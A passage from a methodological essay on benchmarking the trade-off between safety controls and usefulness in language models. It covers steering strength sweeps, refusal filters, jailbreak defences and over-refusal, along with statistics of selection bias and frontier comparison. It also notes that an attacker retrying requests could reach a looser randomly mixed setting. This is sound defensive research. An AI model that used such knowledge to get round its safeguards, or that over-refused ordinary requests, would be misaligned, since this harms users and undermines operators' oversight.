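Advocates of a single setting can reply that a frontier measured on ordinary questions is probably too optimistic. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAA raised the share of refusals from 74% to 82%. When *FaithSteer-BENCH* relabelled the options as 1 and 2, the share fell to 56%, and in Chinese it was 58%. The paper doesn't report unsteered results under these conditions, so the model itself may account for part of the fall. Even so, an operator who had seen only the ordinary results would have overestimated how often the steered model refuses under these conditions.

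Stress tests could also change the shape of the frontier, since a setting with a slightly smaller gain on ordinary questions might keep much more of that gain under stress. Castillo and colleagues' attack tests couldn't have shown this because they used only one strength per method. Testing every setting takes many more runs. Nine strengths and six stress tests require 54 runs for each model, method and behaviour, compared with six for a single strength. If researchers then report the best of the nine under each stress test, they are again retuning the strength for each test.

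A benchmark that tests one fixed setting can still use a sweep to choose it, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* did to find its operating points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who describe current choices of strength as "largely heuristic", suggest first finding the highest strength at which the output does not clearly degenerate, then applying their limit on lost quality only below that strength. The operator can then freeze the setting and test it on new questions and under stress, as Raj did with held-out questions and Cai and colleagues did for maths.

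Both sides can accept running the sweep first and the frozen test second. The sweep shows which settings are worth considering for a given operator's priorities, and the frozen test shows whether the chosen setting works. If it fails, the operator can choose another from the sweep, but needs new questions to test it.

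## What a benchmark of full frontiers would need to measure

A benchmark that sweeps a control and then tests one frozen setting needs rules for both stages, or two teams could sweep the same control and publish curves that can't be compared. OTBench, introduced in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), already does much of this for a related trade-off. It compares methods that cut a model's reasoning short to save tokens. It sweeps each method's setting, plots accuracy against tokens, and keeps the final test questions separate from those used for tuning. A benchmark of trust and utility could copy most of that design, but would have to track more scores.

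### The range and spacing of settings

Every sweep should include a run with the control switched off, because all gains and losses are relative to that point. For a filter, this run also shows which requests the model would have refused anyway. Some controls need two such baselines. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that limits how much of a model's internal computation a request can use. By definition, its highest setting restores the original model, but installing the control involves replacing weight matrices with approximations and fine-tuning them, so that setting may not behave exactly like the model users had before. A benchmark should test both the highest setting and the model from before the control was installed.

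At the strict end, the sweep should continue until utility has clearly collapsed or the trust score has stopped rising. Too narrow a range can make an approach look useless. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) steers individual features inside a model, varying both the number of features and the strength. It found that robust protection often takes tens to hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier researchers, who steered only a handful, judged the approach ineffective.

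A benchmark should usually space its settings unevenly. For steering, eleven strengths, each 1.5 times the last, would cover relative doses from 0.02 to 1.15, which includes the usable limits that Bhandari and Wade found on four models. The benchmark should also test a few random directions as a check. Where two neighbouring settings differ by more than about 10 points on a main score, it should add another between them. For policies without a numerical setting, it should check that each step has an effect, since three of the five policy packs that Sigdel and Baral tested gave the same safety and success rates.

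### Six separate scores

| Score | What to test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust target | Attacks, misleading questions or whatever else the control is for | Whether the control works |
| Harmless requests | One set that resembles harmful requests and one of ordinary traffic | Over-refusal |
| Fluency | Open-ended answers, including those that never finish | Repetition and broken text |
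| Accuracy | Questions like those that the operator's users ask | Wrong answers in normal use |
| Untargeted skills | Long written tasks that played no part in tuning | Damage that multiple-choice tests miss |
| Computing cost | Time and tokens per answer on fixed hardware | Settings too slow or expensive to run |

A benchmark needs to report the trust score separately from the score for harmless requests, because a control can maximise the first by ruining the second. *ASGuard* (2025) compares defences on Llama 3.1. One of them, Circuit Breaker, stopped every attack, but its robustness score, which over-refusal lowers, was only 30.6, compared with 71.8 for the paper's own method.

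Multiplying scores hides differences much as AxBench's harmonic mean does. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests models on a word game in which a message must show an ally that the model knows a secret word without revealing it to an adversary. GPT-5.4 scored 63 for usefulness to the ally and 50 for leakage to the adversary, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 and 69. Their combined scores, which multiply usefulness by one minus leakage for each message, were 21.0 and 22.2. These combined scores barely distinguish the two models, although someone guarding a trade secret would choose differently from someone writing hints for students.

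A benchmark also needs more than one number for computing time. Bai and colleagues describe a common measure that divides each prompt's response time with the control by its response time without it, then averages the ratios. If one answer slows from 1 second to 3 and another stays at 20 seconds, the average ratio is 2, although total time rises by less than 10%. Reporting total time as well would show that the delay falls on short answers.

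### Fixed prompts and judges, and every point published

All settings should get the same test items, system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. Otherwise, a difference between two points may come from the prompts. The judge model and its instructions should also stay fixed, because a model update halfway through a sweep would change the grading for later settings.

Several judges are better than one. Avsian and Heck used three, whose rankings of the models agreed closely, with rank correlations of about 0.90 or more on every score. The judges matched the most common human answer on 89% of items about usefulness to the ally but only 67% of items about leakage. A benchmark with the same gap would measure usefulness much more reliably than leakage, so it should check its judges against people on each axis separately.

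The benchmark should publish every operating point, including the dominated ones. A setting that scores worse on both trust and utility may be the cheapest to run, or a second test may show that it is no worse. Dominated points also help show where trust or utility starts to fall steeply. If the benchmark also published results for each test item, other researchers could apply their own weights and test whether two settings really differ.

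Some published frontiers are drawn without varying any settings. *DreamGuard* (2026) draws one for agent guardrails from a single point per guardrail, measured on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. DreamGuard was safe in 35 of the unsafe cases and its nearest rival, TS-Guard, in 32, with equal utility. A difference of three cases is too small to show which is safer, and a slightly stricter setting might have put TS-Guard ahead.

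### The luckiest of twenty settings

Suppose that a control has 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and that a researcher tests each on 500 different questions. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting will appear to score about 3.8 points more than it should. The researcher would report 73.8% for a control whose settings make no difference.

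Random error affects both axes of a frontier. If the 20 settings also have identical true trust scores, and the errors in trust and accuracy are independent, an average of about 3.6 settings will look undominated. A plot of those settings would look like a real trade-off.

Using the same 500 questions for every setting reduces the bias. An easy set of questions then raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any one setting win. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two settings' results on the same question, the bias is roughly

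$$1.87 \times 2.05 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

percentage points. With $\rho = 0.75$, that is 1.9 points, half the original bias. But the shared luck is still there. All 20 scores may be two points too high because the questions were easy, and no comparison between the settings would reveal it.

The remedy is to retest the chosen settings on fresh questions. Chance will affect those scores too, but it can't have influenced the choice. Retesting all 20 and picking the best again would bring the bias back.

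*The Safety Operator* (2026) shows how much results can change on fresh data. In its experiments with an earlier steering method, DRO, 137 versions seemed to beat a written safety prompt on both attack success and over-refusal, but only 88 still did on a held-out test. The paper's own method kept its advantage in ten of eleven versions. The paper concludes that its method's improvements are more reliable, but with only eleven versions, the difference could be due to chance.

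OTBench's reference results are vulnerable to the same bias. Guan and colleagues stopped each recorded line of reasoning about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each stopping point. Accuracy at the best point was on average 9 points higher than after full reasoning, which they treat as a measure of overthinking. But if a line of reasoning had 32 stopping points and a true accuracy of 70% at each, the best point would score about 91% by luck alone with 16 answers per point. The effect is smaller when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so this is an unfavourable case, but selection bias probably accounts for some of the 9 points. Using eight of the answers to choose the stopping point and the other eight to score it would remove the bias.

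### Confidence bands

Ordinary 95% intervals around each point understate the uncertainty of the whole frontier. With 20 settings and two scores there are 40 intervals, and if their errors were independent, the chance that all 40 contain the true values would be $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. To raise that chance to 95%, each interval has to extend about 3.2 standard errors in both directions instead of 1.96. In the example above, the margin grows from 4.0 to 6.6 points.

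These wider intervals give a simple band for the whole frontier. Let $T^-$ and $T^+$ be the lower and upper limits for a setting's trust score, and $U^-$ and $U^+$ those for its utility. The best utility $F(t)$ available at a trust score of at least $t$ then lies between

$$\max\{U^-(s) : T^-(s) \ge t\} \quad\text{and}\quad \max\{U^+(s) : T^+(s) \ge t\}.$$

If all 40 intervals contain their true values, the band contains the true frontier of the tested settings at every trust level simultaneously. The band also accounts for picking the best settings after seeing the results, because there is an interval for every tested setting. It doesn't account for untested settings, which could change the frontier.

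When settings share test questions, researchers can often narrow the band by resampling. They draw 500 questions with replacement, keep each question's results at all settings together, and recompute every score. They repeat this a few thousand times, each time recording the largest deviation of any score from its original value, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces 3.2 as the multiplier.

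Research on fairness in classifiers has developed more formal tools. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) puts a band around the curve of accuracy against unfairness. A classifier on the worse side of the band can probably be improved, and a result on the better side is unlikely to be achievable within the class of models considered. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies guarantees for limited samples.

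*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) builds a confidence set for the whole frontier when researchers observe outcomes for only some people. An operator's logs have a similar gap because they contain no answers to the requests that a filter blocked. A benchmark can avoid this gap by generating answers to the blocked requests too.

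### Three ways to rank frontiers

Control X dominates control Y over a stated range of trust scores if X's best utility is at least as high as Y's throughout the range and higher somewhere in it. Dominance is the most convincing result because it holds for any choice of priorities within the range. Often, though, neither control dominates because their frontiers cross.

A comparison at matched trust measures how much utility each control keeps at the same trust score. It gives operators a usable number, such as six more harmless requests answered out of every hundred. Matching at only one trust level reduces the comparison to a single operating point again, so a benchmark should specify several levels before anyone sees the results. Guan and colleagues match on cost instead of trust and compare measured points without interpolating between them. Rauba and colleagues set a utility target and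 look for the least privilege that meets it.

Hypervolume reduces a whole frontier to one number. With two scores, it is the area that the frontier dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Suppose that X reaches (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8), with trust first, and Y reaches only (0.7, 0.8). From the origin (0, 0), the hypervolumes are

$$X: \; 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.56,$$

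$$Y: \; 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56.$$

The subtraction removes the area that X's two rectangles share.

The tie is misleading because an operator who needs a trust score of 0.6 gets twice as much utility from Y, while one who needs 0.9 can use only X. Moving the reference point can break the tie in favor of either one. At (0.6, 0), X leads 0.12 to 0.08, and at (0, 0.3), Y leads 0.35 to 0.29.

Hypervolume is useful for tracking whether a search is still improving a frontier, and it gives higher scores to controls that cover a wide range. But a leaderboard ranked mainly by hypervolume would give weight to regions where nobody would operate. A benchmark would do better to rank by utility at several trust levels, report dominance where it exists, and include hypervolume and its reference point as a supplement.

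### Mixing two settings at random

An operator can also reach points between two settings by using each for a random share of requests. If a share $q$ goes to the first setting, the average scores are

$$T = qT_1 + (1-q)T_2, \qquad U = qU_1 + (1-q)U_2.$$

Using X's two settings equally often gives (0.7, 0.6), which neither setting reaches alone. Counting mixtures in all proportions raises X's hypervolume from 0.56 to 0.64 and leaves Y's unchanged, so benchmark designers have to decide whether mixtures count before ranking anything. The safest course is to base the ranking on the measured points and draw the mixtures as a separate dotted line.

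Mixing also fills in any dents in the frontier, so the set of reachable averages is convex. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides estimates and tests for frontiers of that shape.

Random mixing is reasonable when only averages matter and nobody gains by retrying. For example, a company on a fixed budget could send a random 40% of routine questions to a more expensive model. Mixing is a bad idea against attackers, because if half of all requests get the looser setting, someone who tries five times has a 97% chance of reaching it. Assigning each account permanently to one setting makes retrying harder, but two customers with the same question would then be treated differently, which would be hard to defend in medicine or lending. Mixing also can't satisfy a limit that applies to every answer.

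The formula also works only for scores that are averages over requests, so it doesn't apply to perplexity or to the delay on the slowest 5% of answers. Eshraghi and colleagues changed the setting within an answer, and the formula doesn't describe that either, because each token affects the next.

### What the full design costs

The most common objection to full frontiers is how much computing they require. A benchmark could test five controls on four models, with eleven settings per control plus one shared "off" point per model. It would use 500 prompts for each of five test sets: the trust target, confusing but harmless requests, ordinary requests (which also supply the fluency score), accuracy, and a skill the controls don't target. The same runs would also measure computing use. Researchers would then pick three settings for each control on each model, retest them and the "off" points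 on new prompts, and put them through six stress tests of 500 prompts each.

| Stage | Operating points | Prompts per point | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 224 | 2,500 | 560,000 |
| Retest on new prompts | 64 | 2,500 | 160,000 |
| Stress tests | 64 | 3,000 | 192,000 |
| Total | | | 912,000 |

At 500 tokens per answer, that is about 456 million tokens. One graphics processor generating 2,000 tokens per second would finish in under three days, though a large model would be much slower. Guan and colleagues generated 70.5 billion reasoning tokens, about 150 times as many. Judging could well take more compute than generation, because a capable judge has to read hundreds of thousands of answers. Testing agents would also take far more, since one test item may involve dozens of tool calls.

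Some controls take less computation to sweep than others. One set of answers is enough to test every threshold of a filter. OTBench similarly stores the results for every stopping point on 92,448 lines of reasoning, so anyone can score a new stopping rule by looking up the points it selects. Steering, however, requires generating new text at each strength.

### Searching instead of sweeping

A full grid becomes impractical when a control has several dials. Five dials with four values each have 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination on 2,500 prompts would take 2.56 million answers for one control on one model. An adaptive search instead uses the results so far to decide which combination to try next.

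Avent, González and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, developed such a search for differential privacy, which protects individuals' records by adding random noise to a computation. They wanted to train small classifiers that were as private and as accurate as possible, and five training settings affected the outcome. Their method starts with 16 random combinations and fits a statistical model that predicts privacy and accuracy, with uncertainty, for combinations it hasn't tried. It then picks the combination with the highest value of

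$$\text{probability of improving the frontier} \times \text{predicted gain in hypervolume},$$

runs it, updates the predictions and repeats.

On an income dataset, 256 combinations chosen this way gave a frontier similar to that from 1,500 random ones. The search also beat grids of 243 and 1,024 combinations. Choosing all the combinations took about 45 seconds, a negligible share of the total time. Avent and colleagues also plotted separate frontiers for the best and worst of their repeated runs, so decision-makers could see how much results vary at the same setting.

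Its main weakness is that the runs can't happen at the same time, because each choice depends on the previous result. *{PF}²ES* (2022), a later method, supports parallel runs and chooses points to reduce uncertainty about the frontier. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) treats the frontier as random, which lets a search report a range of plausible frontiers. For steering with two parameters, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* suggests either this kind of search or Hyperband, which tests many settings briefly and continues only with the promising ones.

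A benchmark should use adaptive search only to find candidate settings. The search selects points that look good, so retesting them on fresh data is even more important than it is for a sweep. Each method should also get the same search budget, or the one with the most attempts will have an advantage. For a method with one adjustable parameter, sweeping a dozen settings is simpler and probably good enough.

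### Many scores and closed models

A frontier in six dimensions may exclude almost nothing. If 20 settings had unrelated random scores, on average about 3.6 would be undominated on two scores and about 16.5 on six. Real scores are related, so the problem is usually less severe, but a list of 16 "optimal" settings is little help in choosing one.

Operators can reduce the number of dimensions by turning some scores into limits, as quality gates do. An operator whose service must answer within ten seconds and keep over-refusal below 2% can discard the settings that fail either limit, then compare the rest on trust and accuracy. The benchmark can publish the full table for readers to filter, but it shouldn't choose the limits for everyone.

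Averaging over tasks is a worse solution. *MoMHa* (2026) searches for better software to run around a model, with accuracy, safety and token use as objectives. It notes that its combined plot hides which objective each rival method loses on in each domain, and adds separate plots for all 17 domains.

The provider of a closed model may expose only one setting of its internal safeguards. A benchmark can then report only that operating point, with the model version and date, and shouldn't draw a curve through it. If the provider offers several safeguard levels, the benchmark can report a point for each.

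Researchers can still sweep controls placed around a closed model. *Safety Game* (2025) selects among several candidate answers under an adjustable safety budget. In a 12-point sweep with an external safety classifier and 440 unsafe prompts, the expected rate of answers that fulfilled the request rose smoothly from 0.9% at the strictest setting to 72.5% at the loosest. Measuring the loss on harmless prompts would need a separate test. The sweep also used 16 candidate answers per prompt, and the results should include that extra computation.

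### A minimum for smaller papers

The full design may be too large for a paper that introduces one control. The smaller version below needs about 9,000 answers for one control on one model, roughly a fifth as many as the full design needs for the same pair. It can't trace a frontier, but it shows whether the recommended setting is close to a steep loss and whether that setting's results hold on new data.

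| Item | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Settings | Off, the recommended setting, and one clearly weaker and one clearly stronger setting |
| Scores | The trust target, refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy on a long written task, each reported separately |
| Test items | The same 500 items per score at every setting, with standard errors |
| Computing cost | Total time and tokens, with and without the control |
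| Tuning | Every setting tried, the data used to choose between them, and the rule for choosing |
| Confirmation | "Off" and the recommended setting, retested on 500 new items per score |
| Judges | Model version, instructions, and agreement with people on a sample |
| Published data | Every operating point, including dominated ones, and the result for each item |
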